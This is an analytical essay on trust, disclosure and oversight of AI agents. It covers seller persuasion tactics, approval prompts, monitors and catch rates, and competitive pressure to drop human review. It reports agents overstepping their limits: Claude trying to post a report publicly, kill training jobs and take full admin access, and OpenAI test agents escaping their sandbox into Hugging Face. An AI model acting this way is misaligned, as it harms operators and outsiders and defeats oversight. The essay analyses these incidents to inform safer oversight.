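| Advice to sellers | What it tells users about reliability |
|---|---|
| State the agent's limits and show where it fails | A good deal |
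| Show proof of successful outcomes | Something, if the seller also reports the failures |
| Explain the agent's process in detail | Something, if the explanation is accurate |
| Pair the agent with a credible human expert | Something, if the expert really checks its work |
| Call the agent "learning" or "improving" | Little, even if it's true |
| Avoid an overly warm personality | Nothing, though warmth could mislead people too |
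| Use precise figures where rounded ones would do | Nothing |
| Create a sense of ownership, for example by naming the agent | Nothing |
| Point to full inboxes and deadlines | Nothing |
| Require approvals, and show how to stop or reverse actions | Little, but it can limit the damage |
| Keep people attentive when the stakes are high | Little, but it can limit the damage |

The advice on limits helps both sellers and users. Solis, in *AI Agents Won’t Transform Work Until Humans Trust the Work*, explains that people work more confidently with a system if they know where it is likely to fail, because they know when to step in. This confidence is close to calibrated trust. Solis contributed to the guide on behalf of ServiceNow, which sells agents to businesses, so at least one seller sees value in the advice.

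Solis reports that in one study, proof of success raised people's belief in an AI's future accuracy by up to 22.1%. But buyers can learn from such proof only if they also know how many tasks the agent attempted. An agent that fails half the time will still have 5,000 successes after 10,000 tasks.

Detailed explanations have a similar weakness. *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability* (Ashbach, 2025) describes research in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's own confidence. A warning that an agent is unsure whose files it is about to delete would help the user more than a fluent account of its procedure.

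### Where the figures come from

Wharton's summary of the guide gives two figures, and Solis gives several more. Neither names the studies the figures come from, so the matches suggested here are likely but not certain.

According to the summary, psychological ownership, such as naming the agent, increases adoption by up to 20%. Solis attributes the same figure to personalization, a broader idea. Research on naming supports the general claim. Across three studies, Stoner, Loken and Stadler Blank (2018), in *The Name Game*, found that people who named a product rated it more highly and were more willing to buy it. A name that seemed fitting and creative made the product feel like theirs. These were ordinary consumer products, and naming them did not improve them. Naming an agent likewise gives users no new evidence about whether to trust it with, for example, their email password.

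Precise numbers reportedly raised trust in AI recommendations by 12%. Precision is useful when the extra digits carry information, but the guide recommends it even where rounded figures seem easier. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (2022) reports a preregistered randomized experiment in which people read news stories containing either precise or rounded numbers, then tried to recall or estimate the quantities. Those who had seen rounded numbers came closer to the precise values. Extra digits may therefore make people trust a figure more even though they understand it less well.

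Solis also reports that people chose an AI labelled "learning" 55% of the time, compared with 43% without the label. These figures may come from *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which describes five studies with 1,167 participants who could use algorithms for financial or medical tasks. The label increased use, but the effect was larger once the algorithm's advice had improved past a certain point, so participants were also responding to accuracy. The label is fair for an algorithm that improves with experience. But many agents improve only when the developer releases a new model, and calling such an agent "learning" invites users to forgive mistakes it will repeat.

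The advice to point to full inboxes and deadlines is the hardest to defend. According to Solis, people relied on AI recommendations 48% of the time under pressure and 39% of the time under less pressure. A probable source is *Algorithm Reliance*, a laboratory experiment in which participants served customers with or without advice from an algorithm. They followed the advice more when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Participants with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people working alone, but those with the worse one did slightly worse.

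It can be sensible to rely more on advice when busy, because time is worth more then. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2022), an earlier version of the research, also found that the effect of a heavy workload grew over time, because busy participants got more experience with the algorithm and more feedback on it. Some of the extra reliance was therefore probably based on evidence, which a reminder about a full inbox does not provide.

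For agents, pressure could also weaken review, as some practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study described. Suppose pressure raises delegation by 23%, as in Solis's figures, and lowers the catch rate from 13.6% to 5%. In the simple model of harm, about 35% more harmful actions would get through.

The other two figures concern people's reasons for holding back. Wharton's summary reports that worries about control made up 26% of the weight in the decision to adopt AI, and Solis adds that privacy made up 31%. Figures like these usually come from experiments in which people choose between invented products and researchers work out how much each feature affected the choice. One worry in the summary is being unable to audit what an agent does. A seller can answer that worry by making the agent easy to audit or by making users feel better about an agent they still can't audit, and the 26% figure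 doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Why slight control reassures people

The guide draws on research that began with studies of people refusing good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that forecasters lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Many avoided the algorithm even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster, but most chose to use it when they had no information about its performance.

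Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then looked for a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to estimate the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a maths test, and paid up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model's estimates instead of their own, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that the model missed by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its estimates unchanged, compared with 73% when they could overrule half of the estimates and 76% when they could adjust every estimate by up to ten percentiles.

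A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could adjust the model.

| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---:|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

The model's estimates were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, so letting people adjust them by up to two could remove only about 11% of the error, even if every adjustment went in the right direction. People with this limit moved the estimates by an average of just 1.33 percentiles. Yet this nearly useless control raised the model's uptake by 21 percentage points.

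The model forecast better than the participants did, so the groups that could adjust it made smaller errors and earned more. But letting people adjust forecasts would work just as well for selling a bad model. In a third experiment, people who could modify the model's forecasts were also more likely to believe that it was better than they were, although everyone had the same model.

Approval prompts give users similar control. The guide recommends that sellers design agents to ask for approval, show users where they can pause or reverse an action, and keep people attentive when the stakes are high. This is its most responsible advice, and coding agents have moved in a less cautious direction. If users read the prompts, or at least use the stop button, these features will prevent some harm. If users approve nearly everything, the prompts will still make them feel in control and may persuade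 them to delegate more. At the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, a small rise in hazardous delegation would cancel the protection.

Wharton Human-AI Research's *The Real Barrier to AI Agent Adoption Isn’t Technology*, an account of the launch event, recognizes part of this problem. It warns that as an agent becomes more accurate, people have less reason to check it carefully and staying vigilant becomes harder. It recommends giving overseers proper incentives and being realistic about their attention. A seller who takes only the advice about adding approvals would miss these points.

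The earlier research is also in tension with the advice to highlight failures, because it suggests that sellers who disclose them may lose customers even when the product is good. In the 2016 experiments, fewer than half of the people who couldn't adjust the model chose it after learning its average error. In the 2015 experiments, most people who knew nothing about the algorithm's performance chose it. The comparison is rough because it comes from separate studies, but learning the average error seems to have put people off a model that was better than they were.

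### What the sellers of 30 agents had published

In all these experiments, the researchers knew how good the algorithm was, but buyers of agents usually have to rely on what the seller publishes. At the end of 2025, that wasn't much. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for public information about 30 prominent agents: 12 chat products, five that operate web browsers or devices, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, and 135 of the 240 entries were blank.

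| What the seller had made public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---:|
| A program for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 at most |
| A safety document about the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside organization | 3 |

Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own safety documents. One passage in the paper gives the number as two, but the main findings list all four. Claude Code was the only product with all eight kinds of information. The products from Moonshot and Manus had one kind each.

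A seller with a blank entry may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded at all, and four sent substantive comments. The companies may have ignored an academic request, but a seller with good test results could easily have mentioned them.

Most of these agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which publish safety tests of their models. Those tests help, but they can't show what an agent will do with a particular set of tools and permissions. For example, testing the model alone couldn't have revealed the combination of flaws behind the PocketOS deletion.

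Disclosure was also poor where users had least control. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, worked with more autonomy than ChatGPT Agent and, unlike it, didn't ask for approval at sensitive steps. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. Security researchers had found several ways to attack it with malicious web pages or links. Among the business platforms, 66% of the safety entries were blank, compared with 44% for chat products.

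Google, ServiceNow and Zapier contributed to the Wharton guide and also have agents in the Index. Staufer and colleagues note that builder platforms such as Zapier's generally offer optional guardrails and publish little about built-in protections. Customers therefore decide how to make their agents safe with limited information about what the agents do by default.

The figures are nearly a year old. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes them as a snapshot of December 31, 2025, and the project has not published a newer edition. Anthropic has since published its evidence for auto mode, and OpenAI has published its tests of Codex's automated reviewer. Both companies were already among the most open, so these publications don't indicate that the other sellers now disclose as much.

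### Why persuading pays better than testing

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can go wrong when buyers can't judge quality. In his example, the owner of a used car knows whether it is a "lemon", or bad car, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers will therefore pay only what a car of average quality is worth. That price is too low for people with good cars, so they stop selling, which lowers the average quality further. In the worst case nobody trades, even though many buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

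The same can happen with agents. Suppose a safe agent is worth $40 a month to a customer and costs $30 to provide, including careful testing. A risky one is worth $10 and costs $5. If half the agents on sale are safe and customers can't tell which, they will pay at most $25. The safe seller loses $5 a month on every customer and has to leave the market or cut back on testing. Customers then expect every agent to be risky and offer $10.

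In this market the customers' reluctance is sensible. Better use of psychology wouldn't improve the product, but it could improve sales. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue can spend $100,000 on either a marketing campaign or a public audit, and any change in revenue counts as profit. The campaign reliably raises revenue by 5%, for a net gain of $400,000. The audit raises revenue by 15% if it goes well and lowers it by 20% if it goes badly. The company thinks there is a one in three chance that it goes badly, so the expected net gain from the audit is about $233,000.

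The company does best by paying for the audit and publishing the results only if they are good, which has an expected gain of $900,000 in this example. Buyers would then see mostly flattering results, though each may be true.

In theory, buyers could push sellers to disclose safety results by treating silence as a bad sign. Companies with the best results would publish them, the next best would publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and eventually only the worst would stay silent. The Index suggests that this hadn't happened by the end of 2025. Sellers can have innocent reasons for silence, such as the cost of testing, and no standard test makes results comparable. Many buyers also don't notice what a seller has left out.

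Agents differ from used cars in two ways that make the problem harder. The seller may not know the quality either, because serious failures can be too rare to appear in testing. And some of the harm falls on people who never bought the agent, so even a well-informed customer would pay for less safety than everyone affected needs. Customers can see within a day whether an agent is useful, which encourages sellers to compete on usefulness instead of safety.

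### Pressures to be honest

Akerlof noted that institutions like guarantees, brand names and professional licences can repair such markets. Sellers of agents face several pressures of this kind, but the pressures are uneven.

Unhappy customers can leave, and research on algorithm aversion and the number of large enterprises that have rolled back customer-facing agents suggest that they punish obvious failures fairly hard. But customers may not see rare failures. A person who gives an agent 5,000 tasks a year has a 61% chance of seeing no serious failure if the true rate is one in 10,000. If the rate is twice as high, the chance is still 37%. A year without a serious failure is therefore weak evidence that the customer bought the safer agent.

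Liability should make sellers care about failures that customers don't foresee. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. But the award was only about C$800, and it was against the airline that used the chatbot, not a company that supplied one. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, and for lost data only if they didn't use the data professionally, so a European company in PocketOS's position couldn't rely on it.

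It can also be hard to decide who is responsible, as it was after the PocketOS deletion, because each party controls only part of the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe a chain of companies that supply the model, the platform and the tools, with a customer who configures the result.

Insurers would have to pay for an agent's failures, so they could demand evidence that individual buyers can't. This works when they have data, as they do for Waymo's cars, but nobody has comparable data for agents. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses the agent. That might lead the business to ask the seller harder questions, but only if it knows about the exclusion before a loss occurs.

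Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard. The usual ones, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, concern how an organization protects information, so a company can deserve its certificate and still sell an agent that deletes the wrong files. HubSpot's agent builder has several such certifications, and an outside firm tried to break into it, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test.

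Regulators can act against false claims, as California's did over Tesla's names. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on general text. DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000. Cases like these discourage specific false statements, but they don't make sellers publish safety results. A customer who gives an agent a friendly name also has no false claim to complain about. Describing an agent as "learning" is riskier for sellers, because that claim could be false.

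These pressures seem strongest where an outsider can expose the seller. The sellers of 18 of the 30 agents had a program for reporting security flaws, probably because researchers will find flaws anyway and might otherwise publish them first. Ordinary mistakes an agent makes while following a vague request attract less attention, and few sellers had published anything about them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

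Utah has begun to let software do a small part of doctors' licensed work, under supervision that decreases in stages. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review decisions after they take effect, and after that they review a weekly sample.

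Nolla's approach is closer to sound release than anything in the Wharton guide. Nolla doesn't gain more autonomy by making patients feel comfortable, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the damage from a bad decision even if a reviewer misses it.

A pilot with 500 patients still provides limited evidence. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The calculation assumes that patients face similar risks and that the software doesn't change. If none of the 500 patients were harmed, the pilot could rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above about 0.6%.

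| Patients in a row without harm | Highest rate still plausible | Patients harmed per 100,000 at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The real rate could be far lower than these limits, and for mild acne treatments it probably is. One harmed patient in 500 would raise the limit only to about 0.95%. But a harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would more likely than not fail to appear before review loosens.

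The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harm. If they notice half, the limit after 500 patients doubles to 1.2%. A physician who approves a prescription can't see a reaction that develops two weeks later, and someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions may not read the next one closely. It would help to count corrected prescriptions as well as injured patients, because errors are more common than injuries and show problems sooner.

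Once physicians review only a weekly sample of cases, evidence accumulates slowly. If they checked 20 a week, 3,000 cases would take 150 weeks. Reports from patients and pharmacists could reveal serious problems faster.

An earlier Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, has a wider scope and so provides less evidence about each drug. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes an AI that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, including drugs for hypertension, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If those numbers cover all the drugs, the first stage averages 1.3 patients per drug, and both stages together average 6.5. A good record with blood pressure tablets would reveal little about antidepressants, so it would be much better to count patients separately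 for each class of drug.

The early results also came from the seller. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI generally agreed with physicians during the first five months, but the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah's Office of AI Policy has started an independent review. At the time of the article, months after the pilot began, it was still in its first phase, with doctors checking the AI's work.

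Some researchers think even this is too fast. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach a flawed playbook. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes concerns about drugs that need frequent dose adjustments and patients whose condition can change quickly. The researchers also ask whether federal regulators should review the system as a medical device before anyone uses it.

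Waiting can also do harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* quotes Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, who blames patients' failure to take their medication for over $100 billion a year in avoidable medical expenses. Doctronic sells renewals, so it has a strong incentive to choose a large number, and an AI could prevent only some of those lapses. Still, a patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is worse off.

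Narrower permissions address both worries better than a longer trial of a broad system. PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes another Utah pilot, with Legion Health, in which the AI can renew some psychiatric medications but can't start new ones, change doses or handle controlled substances. Patients must be stable and already have a psychiatrist. Those limits exclude many of the cases where a rare mistake would be most dangerous, so the pilot doesn't need data from tens of thousands of patients to justify starting.

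### The release test

Most of the persuasion the Wharton guide recommends fails the release test. A name, an extra decimal place or a reminder about a full inbox can lead people to delegate more even though they have learned nothing about safety. If naming does raise adoption by 20%, and the new users delegate the same mix of tasks, harmful actions also rise by 20%. The advice to state limits and show failures passes the test, because it can make people less willing to delegate the tasks an agent does badly, but it is also the advice sellers have the most reason to skip.

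At the end of 2025, buyers of most agents in the Index couldn't have applied the test properly, because they had no published results, only their own experience and the seller's reassurances. Published tests alone wouldn't be enough, since many companies have seen agents pass their tests and then fail in front of customers.

Utah's pilots come closer to passing because review loosens after people have checked real cases. But the required number of patients is easy to reach and provides little evidence about rare harms. A schedule for loosening review would be more convincing if it also set the number of errors that would restore full review. Companies that sell software agents could publish the same kind of schedule for each type of action, requiring few checked cases for renaming files and very many for deleting a live database.

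## AI companies' own use of agents, and the pressure of competition

Customers can give an agent very little access or refuse to buy it, but they have no such say over the agents that AI companies run themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced two new models, mentions that the models had already helped the company's engineers move software to new systems in ways that would otherwise have been infeasible. The engineers did that work before most customers could decide whether to trust the models.

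The agents AI companies use in their own work could matter more than most agents the public uses. They may work on the code and computers that train the next model, so a mistake could affect a product that millions of people later use. If they speed up AI research, everyone else also has less time to prepare for the results.

### What Anthropic's staff delegate

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the results of an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, and interviews with 53 of them. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0% to 20% of their work. Even at the company that makes Claude, people who used it often still checked what it did. Respondents may have understood "fully delegate" differently, since some could have counted tasks that needed a light check.

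They seem to be cautious mostly about the right tasks. They tended to delegate work that was self-contained, easy to check or low-stakes, and they supervised high-stakes work more closely. But they also delegated work that bored them, and some used Claude for subjects they knew little about, where mistakes are harder to spot. A security engineer called one of Claude's proposals "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

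Staff soon gave the agent more freedom. According to Anthropic's study of autonomy, the average number of human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff seem to have become less reluctant to delegate, with good reason, as the agent's results improved.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds, though. A Claude model judged which tasks were hardest and whether the agent had succeeded at them. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, so the doubling could be from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. The intervention figure is also an average over all sessions, not just the hard ones. Above all, success doesn't show that the agent worked safely, since an agent that finishes a job by giving itself far too much access may still count as having succeeded.

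### Three actions the checker stopped

Auto mode is now the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic. Anthropic describes three actions that the permission checker stopped there:

- **Publishing a report.** An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to put the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- **Shutting down training.** In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models.
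- **Taking too much access.** A user asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

In at least the first and third cases, as at PocketOS, the task was harmless but the agent chose a dangerous way to do it. Someone who avoided delegating dangerous tasks would still have delegated both of these. Withholding access would have worked better, but setting up access to a cloud account requires considerable power over that account.

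These examples can't be used to estimate the checker's catch rate, because Anthropic chose them and doesn't say how many harmful actions the checker missed internally. But they show how much damage an internal agent can do, so a miss rate that is acceptable on a programmer's laptop may be too high for an AI company's internal agents.

Reviewing the finished code doesn't catch everything either. Anthropic reports in a post about a fault in Claude Code that the change that caused it passed several human and automated reviews, as well as automated tests. The fault made Claude lose track of why it was doing things, and customers complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. This was a problem of quality more than safety, but the reviewers missed it even though they were looking for mistakes in a product their company sells.

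### Teams too large to supervise step by step

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents worked on the same code without active human intervention. They produced a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000.

By November 2026 the teams were much larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999, and no researcher steered them. Anthropic's first version of the proof had taken 11 days, with a researcher directing dozens of agents. The second team had a better model and 47 results from the first proof to build on, so it isn't clear how much of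 the speedup came from the larger team.

Nobody could have approved each of this team's actions. If every agent took one action a minute, the team took about 1.7 million actions. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent 16 seconds on a conventional prompt. At that rate, one person would need about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work, to read a prompt for every action.

Anthropic relied on other safeguards instead. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. An automated check reviewed every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. These safeguards are probably better than a tired human reviewer, but the task suited them unusually well because a computer could check the proof and the agents needed nothing from the outside world. A team of agents maintaining live systems would need access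 to those systems, and no program can certify that the team's work is right.

OpenAI's own agents also rarely wait for a person. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, only three of 10,000 actions reached a person. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is now two years old, and it concerns finished code, which an engineer can review even if nobody watched the agent write it. We therefore can't tell from these figures which company supervises its agents more closely.

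### Incidents during internal testing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, including a research model that it used only internally. The test environment was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet, but OpenAI's technical report says they escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a system for storing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It says the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

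There had been warning signs in May, when agents used Artifactory to communicate with one another, and in early July, when they compromised it and caused an outage. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator and to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

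These were tests of hacking ability with safeguards off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in everyday work. Less serious cases have come from a wider range of settings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

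Hugging Face was harmed by someone else's agents, as was the person who lost a gym reservation to another user's OpenClaw. But an AI company's agents can do far more damage than an individual's.

### Whether slow adoption still buys time

The best argument that users' hesitation matters comes from people who expect AI to change society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" technologies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years.

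They write that slowing down can give people time to shape a technology, but that protecting the status quo for its own sake gets in the way of progress. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as one example of this.

Their argument works well for harms that depend on many people using agents, but less well for automated AI research, because one company can build the agent, use it and benefit from the results. The company needs some managers to agree and a few staff to run the agents. It could use them to improve its models for a year while public use stayed flat, and customers would then get a more capable agent without having become any better at supervising agents.

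How much protection this removes depends on whether agents can do the research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between agents' performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the easily checked tasks.

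Some AI research tasks have a measurable result that an agent can try to improve overnight, such as the speed of a training program, but others do not, such as deciding which question is worth a year of work. Agents could therefore speed up much of the research and still depend on people to direct it. In that case, the need for human judgement, rather than reluctance to delegate, limits the use of agents inside AI companies. That limit will weaken as the agents improve, whatever the public thinks of them.

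### Two firms that would both rather wait

Competition is another reason to doubt that hesitation will last. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile system. If AI does a job better or more cheaply, an institution that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that doesn't, whatever its members prefer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly predicts that where agents are faster or cheaper, some institutions will come to consist only of agents.

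*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause in progress would give institutions time to notice and reverse bad decisions.

Two firms can both drop human approval even when neither wants to, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each firm earns $100 million a year while both keep approval. If only one drops it, that firm can work faster and charge less. Its rival loses $30 million in profit, but the faster firm gains only $15 million because its lower prices pass the rest to customers. Dropping approval also leads to more accidents, which cost the firm $20 million a year and outsiders another $25 million.

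| Yearly profit, in millions | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---:|---:|
| **A keeps approval** | A $100, B $100 | A $70, B $95 |
| **A drops approval** | A $95, B $70 | A $80, B $80 |

If A is sure that B will keep approval, A does best by keeping it too. But if B drops it, A earns $70 million by keeping it and $80 million by dropping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will. B can reason in the same way. Both may drop approval because neither trusts the other to keep it. Each then earns $80 million instead of $100 million, and outsiders bear $50 million in damage.

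This would change if each firm were liable for all the damage it caused. Dropping approval would then cost a firm $45 million. It would earn $70 million if it alone dropped approval and $55 million if both firms did, so it would do better to keep approval whatever its rival did. Liability for anything more than $10 million of the outsiders' losses would be enough.

This works badly for disasters, the harms that matter most here. If the damage comes as a 1% chance each year of a $4.5 billion accident, the average is still $45 million a year. But a firm worth $1 billion can pay at most $1 billion, so it expects to pay at most $10 million a year. It would then profit from dropping approval even if its rival kept requiring it.

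A shared rule can also keep both firms from dropping approval if the expected penalty is more than $10 million. A $30 million fine with a 50% chance of getting caught would be enough. Inspections might work even without a fine, because in this example each firm prefers to keep approval when it is confident that the other will. Publishing how companies supervise their agents could therefore help, even without penalties. But a rule in one country doesn't bind a rival in another, and competition law may limit what rivals can agree on.

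Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in avoiding such a rule, but people catch few dangerous actions, which supports its argument. A better rule might require reviewers, whether people or models, to catch a minimum share of dangerous actions planted as tests. It might also limit what internal agents can access.

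The example assumes that dropping human approval makes accidents more common. If an automated check is better than the people it replaces, the first firm to switch becomes faster and safer, and competition pushes other firms to do the same.

### What companies have done under pressure

There is some evidence that AI companies think like firm A. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective. But this policy is about releasing models, not approving what internal agents do, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has actually lowered its standards.

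Automated approval is harder to interpret. OpenAI released its automated reviewer a month after Anthropic introduced auto mode. Perhaps neither company wanted its customers to wait for approvals when a rival's didn't have to. But both also had users who were tired of approving actions, and similar models that could review the actions instead, so the timing alone is weak evidence of a race.

AI companies also chose caution in several cases, though it took time or money while they were competing. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Anthropic resumed testing only after introducing new security rules. The company also strengthened containment and monitoring, and planned an independent review by METR. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes changes to security, monitoring and alignment, and the technical report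 lists stricter network protections and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI had also temporarily withheld its automated reviewer from the most powerful version of GPT-5.6.

Driverless cars also give some reason to doubt that competition always rewards the least careful firm. Uber and Cruise each lost their driverless-car programs after one serious crash, while Waymo kept growing.

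These companies mostly tightened their controls after failures that outsiders knew about, so they do respond to evidence of problems, at least when it is public. Review inside an AI company could loosen for a long time without causing a public failure, and outsiders would have little way to tell. Anthropic now plans to publish reports on its models' behaviour more often. Outsiders could see much more easily whether review was loosening if those reports included how many actions its internal agents took, how many a person or a checker reviewed, and how many planted dangerous actions got past review.
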